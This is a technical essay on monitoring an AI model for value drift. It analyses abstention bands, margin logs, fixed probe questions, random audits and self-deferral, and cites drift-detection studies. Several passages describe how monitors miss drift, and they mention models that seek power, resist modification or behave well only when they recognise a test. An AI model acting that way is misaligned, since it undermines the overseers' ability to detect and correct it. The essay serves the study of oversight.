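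Regression discontinuity also reveals little about cases far from the edge, for which random deferral gives better evidence. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows that when a system abstains partly at random, analysts can estimate how well it would have done without abstaining, if they use data independent of its training. Palomba and colleagues object that random deferral is impractical and unethical when the alternative is a human expert. The ethical objection is convincing if chance denies review to a request that needs it, but much weaker if the assistant occasionally sends a human a request that it would otherwise have released. Each extra review takes some staff time and causes a short delay, but together these reviews show how often the assistant is wrong above the upper edge, where nobody would otherwise check.

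## The case that a band gives warning, and how much

The time between a band's two jumps may matter more than the size of the jumps, because the developers can use that time to correct the assistant before a file goes out without review.

### Warning time for one request

Solving the score formula for d gives:

d = (1/β) ln(s/(1 − s))

The logarithm is −0.405 at a score of 0.4 and +0.405 at 0.6, so the band spans 0.811/β in d. With β = 10, which makes the curve twice as steep as in the earlier examples, the band runs from −0.041 to +0.041 and spans 0.081. If d rises by 0.01 a week, the insurer's request takes 8.1 weeks to cross it. With β = 50, the band spans 0.016 and the request crosses it in 1.6 weeks.

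People need some of that time to notice the change and correct it, and the values keep drifting while they do. The warning time is what remains:

warning time = w/v − (n + r)

Here w is the width of the band in d, v is the speed of drift, n is the time for someone to notice, and r is the time to respond. Suppose n is three weeks and r is two weeks.

| β | Width in d | Weeks to cross | Warning time in weeks |
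|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.162 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 1.6 | −3.4 |

A negative warning time means the correction comes too late. With β = 50, the assistant releases files to the insurer without review for 3.4 weeks before the developers fix it.

The band's width in d is (2/β) ln((1 − c)/c), where c is the penalty for deferring to review. Lowering c widens the band, so crossing it takes longer. With β = 10, the crossing takes 8.1 weeks at c = 0.4, 43.9 weeks at c = 0.1 and 91.9 weeks at c = 0.01. At c = 0.01, however, the assistant decides by itself only when it is at least 99 per cent sure.

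With a single cutoff at 0.5, the assistant's treatment of the insurer doesn't visibly change until the harmful release itself, at d = 0. With the band, the assistant starts deferring at d = −0.041, so the first visible change comes earlier by half the crossing time, about four weeks. The band also delays unreviewed release by the other half, until d = +0.041.

The early half helps only if someone acts on it. A reviewer who approves whatever arrives will send the file out four weeks sooner than a single cutoff would have. In the later half, a human still sees a request that the assistant would otherwise have released by itself, so an ordinary careful review prevents harm even if no one suspects drift.

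The split changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the earlier example, with a single cutoff at 0.8 and a band from 0.4 to 0.9, crossing the band takes 26 weeks at β = 10. The first visible change comes 17.9 weeks earlier than with the single cutoff, and unreviewed release comes 8.1 weeks later, so most of the benefit depends on someone noticing the first change.

These figures assume that the edges stay fixed, that drift is steady, and that no single update crosses the whole band. They also assume that requests arrive often. If the insurer asks once every two weeks and β = 50, there is about a one in five chance that no request arrives during the 1.6 weeks in the band. In that case, the first sign of drift is an unreviewed release, just as with a single cutoff.

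### Why the deferral rate can stay flat

The deferral rate is the obvious measure to watch when there are many requests, but it can stay constant while d drifts. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a week, with values of d spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, and β = 10. About 81 requests fall in the band. A week of drift adds 0.01 to every d, which moves ten requests into the band from below and ten out at the top, so reviewers still receive about 81 requests in each of the next two weeks.

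The deferral rate stays at 8.1 per cent throughout, and only the content of the reviewers' queue changes. After 8.1 weeks, the assistant releases all the kinds of request that reviewers saw at the start without review, and the queue consists entirely of requests it used to refuse.

In general, the weekly change in the deferral rate is v times the difference between the density of cases at the lower edge and the density at the upper edge, where density means the share of cases per unit of d. The rate rises if cases are denser at the lower edge, falls if they are denser at the upper edge, and stays flat if the densities match. In the even example, the shares of refusals and releases do each change by one percentage point a week, but counting them doesn't require a band.

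The rate is more informative when few cases lie near the cutoff. Suppose half the requests cluster around d = −0.30, where the assistant should refuse, and half around d = +0.30, where it should release. Each cluster follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. As every d rises by 0.01 a week, the figures change like this:

| Week | Deferral rate | Share of the lower cluster released without review |
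|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 8% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 34% |
| 40 | 9.8% | 72% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

By week 10, the deferral rate has risen more than fivefold, while the assistant wrongly releases fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it should refuse. A band works best as an alarm in this situation, and reviewers have little to do until something goes wrong. The scores in Muric and Minton's record-matching system have roughly this shape.

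By week 60, the rate is lower than at the start, and the assistant releases nearly everything. Someone who compared only those two weeks would conclude that the system had become slightly more certain and needed less review. The warning comes while cases are passing through the band, so somebody has to be watching then.

How noticeable the warning is also depends on volume. At 1,000 requests a week, deferrals rise from about 4 a week to 24 by week 10, which is hard to miss. A small clinic with 20 requests a week would go from one deferral every eleven weeks to one every two weeks, and its staff could easily put that down to chance.

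### The margin density study

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, tested a signal very like the deferral rate. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the right answers for those data. The surest way to detect it is to keep checking the model's answers, but this needs a steady supply of human-labelled cases. Sethi and Kantardzic wanted an alarm that needed labels only when it went off.

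Their main classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and is trained to leave a wide strip around it with few cases inside. Margin density is the share of cases that fall in this strip. The strip resembles an abstention band, except that the classifier still labels the cases in it.

Their method, Margin Density Drift Detection, first measures the normal density and its variation on labelled training data, then keeps a running average of the density as new cases arrive. If the average moves more than two standard deviations from normal, in either direction, the system requests labels for the next batch of cases. It retrains the classifier only if those labels confirm that accuracy has dropped.

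The simplest tests used artificial data with two features. Sethi and Kantardzic trained the classifier on 500 cases, drew another 500 from a changed distribution, and compared the two sets.

| What changed | Change in error | Change in margin density |
|---|---|---|
| Cases moved towards the boundary | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Cases moved equally far away from it | 0 | −0.04 |
| One feature drifted across the boundary | +0.19 | +0.43 |
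| Every feature shifted drastically at once | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| Tightly packed classes drifted | +0.41 | −0.72 |

The density rose sharply when cases moved towards the boundary, before many answers were wrong. When cases moved the same distance away from it, the density and the error hardly changed. A standard measure of change in the data rose by the same amount in both tests, so it could not distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one.

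The drastic shift is the important failure. Error rose by 0.50, but the density fell by only 0.05, because the cases ended up on the wrong side of the boundary and well away from it. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice and suggest separate novelty detectors for them. This is less reassuring for value drift, since a change in how much a system cares about privacy could move every request that involves privacy in the same direction. However, the test compares two snapshots, like weeks 0 and 60 in the table of clusters. A gradual shift would probably have moved cases through the strip and raised the density for a time.

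Another test gives a rough idea of how early the signal comes. Sethi and Kantardzic generated data with 20 features, of which the last 15 helped separate the classes, and shifted more features in each successive run. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on some of the features, and the strip contained the cases on which the trees disagreed most. The ensemble's average uncertainty first rose when one useful feature had shifted. The density stayed the same until six had shifted, then jumped by 0.5. The error jumped from 0 to 0.5 when the seventh shifted.

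Sethi and Kantardzic count this in favour of margin density, because an alarm at the first feature would have gone off while the classifier was still answering correctly. Someone who wants warning of drift may prefer the earlier alarm. Counting cases in a fixed band ignores movement outside it, which reduces false alarms but here left only one step between the alarm and the failure.

On real data, the method was nearly as accurate as a detector given every correct label. Across four streams of spam, phishing pages and network attacks, its accuracy with a support vector machine averaged 1.3 percentage points lower, and it needed labels for 5 to 19 per cent of cases. On the spam stream, it reached 87.3 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent with full labels and 57.5 per cent with no updates. On two larger streams, of electricity prices and forest types, it was 1.5 and 2.9 points less accurate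 than the fully labelled detector.

So margin density can often replace continuous labelling, but these results provide little evidence that it gives early warning. When Sethi and Kantardzic introduced drift into six ordinary datasets at a known point, margin density detected it in all six, at about the same time as the detector that tracked errors.

The band's width also mattered. With the tree ensemble, a very narrow band, from 0.475 to 0.525 on a scale of 0 to 1, missed the drift in the phishing data because it caught too few cases. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend widths equivalent to bands ranging from 0.375–0.625 to 0.125–0.875. The assistant's band of 0.4 to 0.6 is slightly narrower than the narrowest of these, so a band wide enough to reduce mistakes may be too narrow to warn of drift reliably.

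### How early uncertainty moves

Later studies have examined more directly whether uncertainty changes before errors do. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, track one minus the probability that a model gives to the right answer. When the score for the insurer's request drifts from 0.18 to 0.38, the assistant still refuses correctly, so its error rate stays the same, but this measure rises from 0.18 to 0.38. Lu and colleagues prove that, if cases are grouped suitably, any change in the error rate comes with a change in the measure's distribution, though the distribution can also change while the error rate stays the same.

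Researchers retrained three kinds of classifier whenever their detector raised an alarm. With classifiers that also learned continuously, this gave the best accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with older detectors. The comparisons measured accuracy, not how early each alarm came. The measure also requires correct answers, which for value drift means judgements made according to the original values.

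The longest warning comes from a monitor that needs no labels. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, report that its readings predicted a model's errors on climate discussions up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Periods the monitor rated as riskier therefore nearly always had more errors. When the system used the monitor to decide when to abstain, error fell by 28 per cent. However, calculating the warning time requires the date when errors will pass a given level, which a rank correlation doesn't provide.

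Other studies measure the delay in noticing, which is n in the warning-time formula. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026), Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues trained copies of an ensemble on recent cases with the labels reversed, and raised an alarm when the pattern of disagreement among its members changed. For ensembles of small neural networks on ten artificial streams, the average delay ranged from 365 to 1,980 cases after abrupt drift and from 643 to 2,863 after gradual drift. Gradual drift took longer to detect on every stream.

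At 500 requests a week, the 643 to 2,863 requests needed for an alarm take 1.3 to 5.7 weeks to arrive, which is less than the 8.1 weeks that a request spends in the band when β = 10. At 100 requests a week, they take 6.4 to 28.6 weeks, and on most of the streams the alarm would come after the request had left the band. These figures indicate only the scale of the problem, because the streams are artificial and their drift isn't value drift. But they do show that slow drift isn't purely a gain, since it increases n as well as the time a request spends in the band.

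The type of model also matters. Sá Neves and colleagues found that the signal was often late or noisy when they used decision trees instead of neural networks. On one stream with gradual drift, the delay rose from 1,475 cases to 3,700. Their explanation is that such trees learn mostly by adding branches and rarely revise old ones, so new evidence produces little disagreement. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also finds that comparisons between detectors depend on the model being monitored. It adds that a reported delay is hard to interpret unless the benchmark specifies how soon after a drift an alarm must come to count as detecting it.

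An early alarm is of little use if it often goes off for harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, also use disagreement between models. Their method rarely raised an alarm when a shift left accuracy intact, and it worked on a large set of hospital records as well as on standard test data. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) instead estimates how a model's performance changes during gradual drift, and has humans label the cases that add most to the estimate's uncertainty.

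A band already produces similar labels, because reviewers decide the cases the system is least sure about. If reviewers judge by the original values, their decisions can reveal drift even when the deferral rate is flat. In the even example, reviewers should approve about half of the deferred requests at the start. After 8.1 weeks, every request in the band has an original d between −0.122 and −0.041, so they should approve only about 31 per cent. At 81 deferrals a week, approvals would fall from about 40 to 25.

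### Drift that leaves the signal unchanged

Some changes have no effect on a model's uncertainty. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested cases in which the right answers changed while the inputs stayed the same. Every label-free measure showed exactly zero change in all periods and both domains tested, because a fixed model gives the same inputs the same scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how a model can then stay confident in answers that have become wrong.

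This limit doesn't apply to value drift. The model changes while the inputs and the right answers stay the same, so the insurer's request gets a new score and can enter the band. But the overall distribution of scores may stay much the same, as the flat deferral rate illustrates.

*Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs an extreme example for a different kind of monitor, one that ranks how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the ranks stop being evenly spread. In the example, the average of the data changes drastically but the ranks stay perfectly even, so no alarm sounds. Combining two measures of unusualness detects that change but may miss others. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) shows that any shift splits into a part that alters the distribution of scores and a part that doesn't. A deferral rate contains even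 less information than the full distribution, since it records only how many scores fall between two edges.

Drift can also affect requests that nobody is making yet. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can give identical answers on all the data used to check them and still behave differently later, if they differ only in how they treat a feature absent from those data. Suppose the assistant starts giving far too much weight to requests from debt collectors, but none arrive for a year. During that year, no score changes and nothing enters the band. When the first such request arrives, its score may already be above 0.6.

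Whether a band gives warning also depends on how the system obtains its confidence score. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 questions about videos, first showing it up to 18 frames and then only 6. With a fixed threshold on the model's stated confidence, abstentions rose from 36.3 to 46.3 per cent of questions. But the probability the model gave its top answer, which Ortiz measured with a separate prompt, barely changed, averaging 0.871 before the cut in frames and 0.876 after it.

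Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't follow the evidence. The frame cut alone is a weak basis for this, because error without abstention rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent, so little drop in confidence would be expected. A clearer example is a test that gave the model only the first half of each video. Accuracy under the separate prompt fell from 82.4 to 77.3 per cent, but the average probability of the top answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so a band on that probability would barely have changed how often the model abstained.

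An abstention band gives little warning when a model is very confident in its errors. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained small models to recognise attacks in network traffic, leaving out one family of attacks at a time, and measured how often they abstained on the missing family. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, they abstained on an average of 37.5 per cent of these attacks in one dataset and almost none in another. Raising the threshold to 0.99 in the second dataset increased the average to only 17.8 per cent. The models classified most of these attacks as normal traffic, usually with confidence of 0.999 or more.

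Santillana also retrained the models with some labelled examples of the missing family. Average abstention at the 0.5 threshold rose to 87.9 per cent in the first dataset and stayed at zero in the second, although the second model became much better at telling attacks from normal traffic. These attacks were unfamiliar cases, not the product of value drift, but the confidence that kept abstention at zero would be just as damaging under drift. Such confidence corresponds to a very large β. With β = 500, a request that drifts by 0.01 a week crosses the band from 0.4 to 0.6 in about a day.

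## The case that monitoring gives the warning and the band is optional

Critics can accept that cases near the boundary give warning of drift and still see no need for a band. Sethi and Kantardzic's margin density method detects drift without deferring any cases. An assistant with a single cutoff at 0.5 could also log each request's margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff, while still deciding every request itself. The log would warn the developers of drift without their having to pay reviewers to handle the cases in a band.

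### Logging margins and counting decisions

A margin log records changes in the score that happen outside the band. As the score for the insurer's request rises from 0.18 to 0.38, the assistant keeps refusing it with or without a band, but the log shows the whole rise.

The previous section's two examples of steady drift, one with requests spread evenly and one with two clusters of requests, allow a comparison. Suppose the developers compare each week with week 0 and investigate once a figure has moved by more than three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. They would expect to start investigating in these weeks:

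| Figure | Needs a band? | Even spread | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average d | No | Week 4 | Week 5 |
| Number of releases, with one cutoff | No | Week 7 | Week 19 |
| Deferral rate | Yes | No change in 45 weeks | Week 9 |

The average gives the signal first because every request contributes to it, while the deferral rate depends on the few requests near the cutoff. In the two-cluster example, if the developers average only the refused requests, they have their signal by week 2, because those requests have similar values of d.

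Counting decisions works worst with two clusters. Hardly any requests cross the cutoff at first, so the number of releases barely changes, and by week 19 the assistant is releasing 14 per cent of the requests it should refuse. But counting works for people who can't see the scores, including many customers of commercial language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23 per cent of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities behind an answer. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIFT-JEV* that counts can also reveal changes that don't show up in confidence, in their case when the correct answers became more or less common.

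Like the deferral rate, both measures can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the assistant's values stay the same. Opposite changes in those values can also cancel out, so an assistant that grows more lenient with insurers and stricter with relatives might keep the same average and release the same number of files. Separate logs for each kind of requester would help, though each would contain fewer cases and take longer to show a trend.

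The log also needs enough precision. With β = 50, the scores at d = −0.30 and d = −0.20 are both below 0.0001, so a log that rounds to two decimal places would record both as 0.00. Recording d itself avoids this.

Margins also show how many decisions could flip together. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a system that accepts a language model's answers to mathematics problems if they score at least 0.90 and sends the rest for review. When the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, the system went from accepting 73 per cent of answers to accepting none. Every accepted answer had been within 0.000015 of the cutoff, so anyone logging margins would have seen the danger beforehand.

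### Fixed test questions

Asking the same questions repeatedly removes the problem of a changing mix. If the questions are about fictional patients, the cliff also becomes useful, because a sudden flip harms no one. Suppose the hospital writes 14 fictional requests with d at −0.02, −0.04 and so on down to −0.28. If every d rises by 0.01 a week, one request flips from refusal to release every two weeks, starting in week 2. The insurer's real request, at −0.30, doesn't flip until week 30. With β = 10, it would enter a band only in week 26.

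Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, show why questions near the boundary work best. Suppose a language model answers yes with probability p, and p follows the same curve as the assistant's score. A small change Δd alters p by about βp(1 − p)Δd, while the chance variation in a single answer is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the signal:

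β√(p(1 − p)) Δd

This is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95, detecting the same drift takes about five times as many answers. Making the model's answers less random has the same effect as raising β. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the randomness approaches zero, a tied question becomes infinitely sensitive to almost any small change, while a question with one clear answer gives no information about the change.

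Chauvin and colleagues' method asks a model short random questions three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. In tests on nine open models with changes of known size, asking five of these questions three times each distinguished changed from unchanged models with a score of 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best method with the same access scored 0.61 at that price. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services. One of these changes matched a provider's announcement that it had substituted a different model.

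*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects similarly small changes by recording the probabilities a model gives after a single fixed word or word fragment. Neither method shows whether a change is for the worse, so a routine software update and a growing bias towards insurers could set off the same alarm.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also measures the direction and size of a change. The tests include 30 questions about whether a model declines resources and influence that its task doesn't require, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The tests also include 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classifies every answer as aligned or not.

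Kaplan measured the noise by having each version of a model answer every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be chance. On the questions about resources and influence, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. It was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. A chosen share of the answers gave subtly harmful advice. The main comparison was with the same model trained only on correct advice, so that the effects of further training in general didn't count as drift. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers about resources and influence, in percentage points:

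| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model had drifted steadily. Readings of its internal activity also showed this drift. When 75 per cent of the answers were harmful, the reading for power-seeking had made 71 per cent of its full shift. In another test at that level, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the measured drift from 21 points to 5. A hospital that tested the model with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could put a badly drifted assistant into service. Kaplan recommends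 testing with reasoning both on and off.

The smallest drift the 30 questions could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Little of the noise came from the classifier, so a better classifier would hardly help. Using more questions would help, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

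These figures give a rough estimate of how long it takes to notice drift. Suppose a model gives aligned answers 85 per cent of the time, its answers follow the assistant's curve with β = 10, and d drifts by 0.01 a week in the wrong direction. An 8-point fall then takes a little over five weeks.

A single overall score can hide drift as easily as an average margin can. In a preliminary run, the share of aligned answers across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

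Fixed questions can, however, cover requests that nobody is making yet. If the assistant starts to favour debt collectors, a test set that includes a request from one will reveal the change before any real collector writes in. The assistant must also treat the questions as it treats real requests. AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than the others, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would still pass. Kaplan also induced the drift deliberately in two small models, so the study doesn't show how well the questions would track a large model that changes gradually during use.

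### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Researchers call this critical slowing down and have tried to use it to predict ecosystem collapses and abrupt climate changes. Similarly, as a bowl gradually flattens, a nudge sends the ball inside it further, and the ball takes longer to roll back.

In the simplest model, disturbances die away at a rate k and random shocks have strength σ. The variance of the fluctuations is σ²/(2k), and the correlation between readings taken a time Δ apart is e^(−kΔ). If k falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the correlation between readings one unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78. At the tipping point k reaches zero, and the system no longer returns to its old state.

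An assistant whose values move steadily past a cutoff may show none of these warning signs. Suppose d for the insurer's request fluctuates slightly around an average that training pushes upwards. The fluctuations die away at the same rate, k, at d = −0.01 as at d = −0.30, because the designers chose the cutoff, and it doesn't affect how the values change. Since k stays the same, so do the variance of d and the correlation between readings, right up to the week the assistant releases the file. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that theory links these signals to changes in which a stable state disappears or loses its stability, not to abrupt changes in general.

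The variance of the score may rise anyway, because the curve is steepest at 0.5 and the same fluctuation in d moves the score more near the cutoff. With β = 5, the score's variance nearly triples between d = −0.30 and d = 0. Recovery is no slower, though the rise could be mistaken for critical slowing down, and the average score already shows the drift. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, gives a related example of a false alarm, in which random noise grows over time and no tipping point is near.

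Value drift could involve real slowing if it reinforced itself, for instance if the assistant were trained on its past releases and each wrong release made the next more likely. Even then, the signal might come late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a measurement that mixes a part of the system that is about to tip with a stable part. Suppose the tipping part contributes a tenth of the variance at first, and an alarm goes off when total variance has risen by half. The tipping part's variance must then grow sixfold, which in their model happens 97 per cent of the way to the tipping point. If the measurement contained only the tipping part, the alarm would come 56 per cent of the way there.

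Proverbio and colleagues looked for these signals in honeybee colonies. Their models of colony collapse do slow down, but one year of simulated data was too short to show this reliably, and in much longer simulations the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant. They also compared temperature records from five infested hives that collapsed and five treated hives that survived. Variance and correlation did little or no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The average temperature did slightly better, scoring 0.57 and 0.66 on two versions of the data, where 0.5 is chance. The case for watching the average is even stronger for an assistant drifting towards a cutoff.

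### Random audits

Scores and counts can't establish whether the assistant's confident decisions are right. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this for systems that approve some payments, block others and send those in between to an analyst. Two situations can have the same scores, decisions and results from past checks, even if every payment the system is now approving is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. Because the records are identical, no calculation from them can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change.

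A random audit has a human check automatic decisions chosen by chance, including those far from the cutoff. Old audits still count only if the error rate can't have risen much since, so Deng makes the operator set an allowance for change in advance. If the audits find no errors, the number needed is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − (a − ρ))

rounded up, where a is the highest acceptable error rate, ρ is the allowance, and δ is the accepted risk of wrongly approving automation. Take a = 2 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. With no allowance for change, 149 clean audits are enough. If the error rate might have risen by 1 percentage point, it takes 299, and if it might have risen by 2, no number is enough. A hospital that audits 25 releases a week needs six weeks to collect the first 149, and value drift continues in the meantime.

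Audits also take up staff time that the band needs. On one set of online payments, Deng found that auditing 5 per cent of cases left people reviewing 27.0 per cent of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10 per cent reduced the total to 23.2 per cent, and auditing 30 per cent raised it to 37.6 per cent.

### What a band adds

Defenders of the band can accept all this and still reply that monitoring doesn't stop harm while people work out what the warning means. In the two-cluster example, the average d raises an alarm in week 5. Suppose the developers then need five weeks to find and fix the cause. During those weeks, an assistant with one cutoff releases about 28 files that it should have refused. With a band, it releases about 9 of them, and a human decides the other 19.

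The developers could instead suspend automatic releases, or introduce a band, as soon as the alarm goes off. This would prevent even more harm if the hospital could find enough reviewers at short notice. But the alarm may never go off if opposite changes cancel out in the average. A permanent band would still send some of the affected requests to a human.

A band also produces human judgements on the cases closest to the boundary. A margin log can show that insurers' requests are scoring higher, but not whether the higher scores are correct, since the hospital may have changed its policy. If reviewers keep refusing requests that score 0.55, the assistant is probably scoring them too high.

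Those judgements give no information about confident mistakes outside the band. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured such mistakes in an AI model choosing the better of two answers. On two benchmarks, 19 and 11 per cent of the model's mistakes were made with enough confidence to pass a rule that defers uncertain cases. The rule was worth having because it would have caught the rest, but only audits could have found the mistakes it let through.

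*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring with an abstention band. A human reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small probability γ. When a spot check finds a mistake, the threshold rises, so humans review more. When ordinary review finds one, the threshold falls slightly. Each mistake found by a spot check counts 1/γ times, to account for mistakes in decisions that nobody checked. If γ is 0.05 and the target is for 10 per cent of mistakes to escape review, a mistake found by a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found by ordinary review.

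The method makes no assumption about the quality of the confidence scores, so it would tolerate an assistant that grew confident in the wrong values, but it does assume that reviewers are always right. In tests on screening unsafe answers from language models, the share of mistakes that escaped was close to the target on one benchmark and slightly above it on another for two of the three versions of the method. Gibbs and colleagues prove that for the simplest version the gap between the actual share and the target is at most

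(1/η + 1/γ)/N

where η sets how far the threshold moves at each step and N is the expected number of mistakes. With 1,000 mistakes, the part that depends on γ is 0.01 if reviewers spot-check one confident decision in 10, and 0.1 if they check one in 100. At one in 1,000 it is 1, and the guarantee is empty.

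## Whether the edges drift along with the values they guard

The earlier warning times assume that the band's edges stay at 0.4 and 0.6 while d changes. Whether they do depends on how the hospital applies them. It could tell the assistant to defer when unsure, and leave it to decide what counts as unsure. It could have a separate program read the assistant's score and send any case scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human. Or it could have a second model, with its own scores, judge whether the assistant should act.

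An assistant that decides for itself when to defer may stop deferring even if its instructions haven't changed. If a separate program applies the abstention band, the edges stay fixed, but the scores it reads may no longer mean the same thing. A judge model's scores stay the same unless someone retrains it, but it may have made some of the same mistakes as the assistant from the start.

### What overconfidence does to an edge

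In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out how an inaccurate estimate changes the rule a system follows. Suppose a system acts when it estimates its chance of being right at τ or higher, and otherwise defers. If its estimates are too high by m, it acts whenever the true chance is at least τ − m, even though its stated cutoff is still τ.

With edges at 0.4 and 0.6, the assistant acts when it is at least 60 per cent sure of its better guess. If it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, it acts when that guess has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. If its better guess is right at least half the time, it then never defers, and the band has no effect. With the same overconfidence, a band from 0.1 to 0.9 would still lead it to defer in some cases, but would work like a band from 0.2 to 0.8.

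Value drift can cause much larger errors than this. Once the assistant's estimate for the insurer's request has drifted from 0.18 to 0.62, it overestimates the chance that release is right by 0.44, so an edge at 0.60 has the same effect as an edge at 0.16 would without drift.

Small errors add fairly little loss, because the extra loss grows with the square of the overconfidence, m. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, acting at a true chance of τ − x loses x more than deferring. When cases are spread evenly, the number that the system decides when it should defer is proportional to m, and each adds an average loss of m/2. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a senior one partway through, and proves a bound that ties the excess loss to the error in the junior's estimates. It concludes that designers gain more from improving those estimates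 than from improving the decision rule.

### When the model decides whether to defer

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the Qwen family. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. The main tasks used records of real human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

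Each prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the hint's accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which is in effect the edge that the model applies to itself.

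The edge was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 81 per cent for a much larger Qwen3.5 model. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100 per cent, so they would probably escalate more than half of cases even if the hint were always right. Neither size nor design predicted a model's edge.

The study compares different models rather than following one as it drifts, so it can't show how fast such an edge moves. But it does show that the edge can move without anyone editing a prompt. If a provider replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, the edge would fall from 91 to 53 per cent.

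Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hint, recorded how often each model escalated, and looked up the hint accuracy that had produced the same rate. That figure, which seemed to reflect the model's estimate of its own accuracy, was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could be misleading. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 per cent was close to its true accuracy of 78, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

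Telling models the penalties for wrong actions and escalations helped if they also reasoned before choosing. When the penalty for a wrong action was four times that for an escalation, the right rule was to escalate below 75 per cent confidence. Qwen3.5-9B initially followed this rule in 62.0 per cent of cases. This rose only to 63.9 per cent when it was told the penalties and was 61.9 per cent when it reasoned without them, but reached 78.8 per cent with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent with both.

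Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model chose correctly in at least 98 per cent of cases in every test, including tests about films, which the training examples didn't cover.

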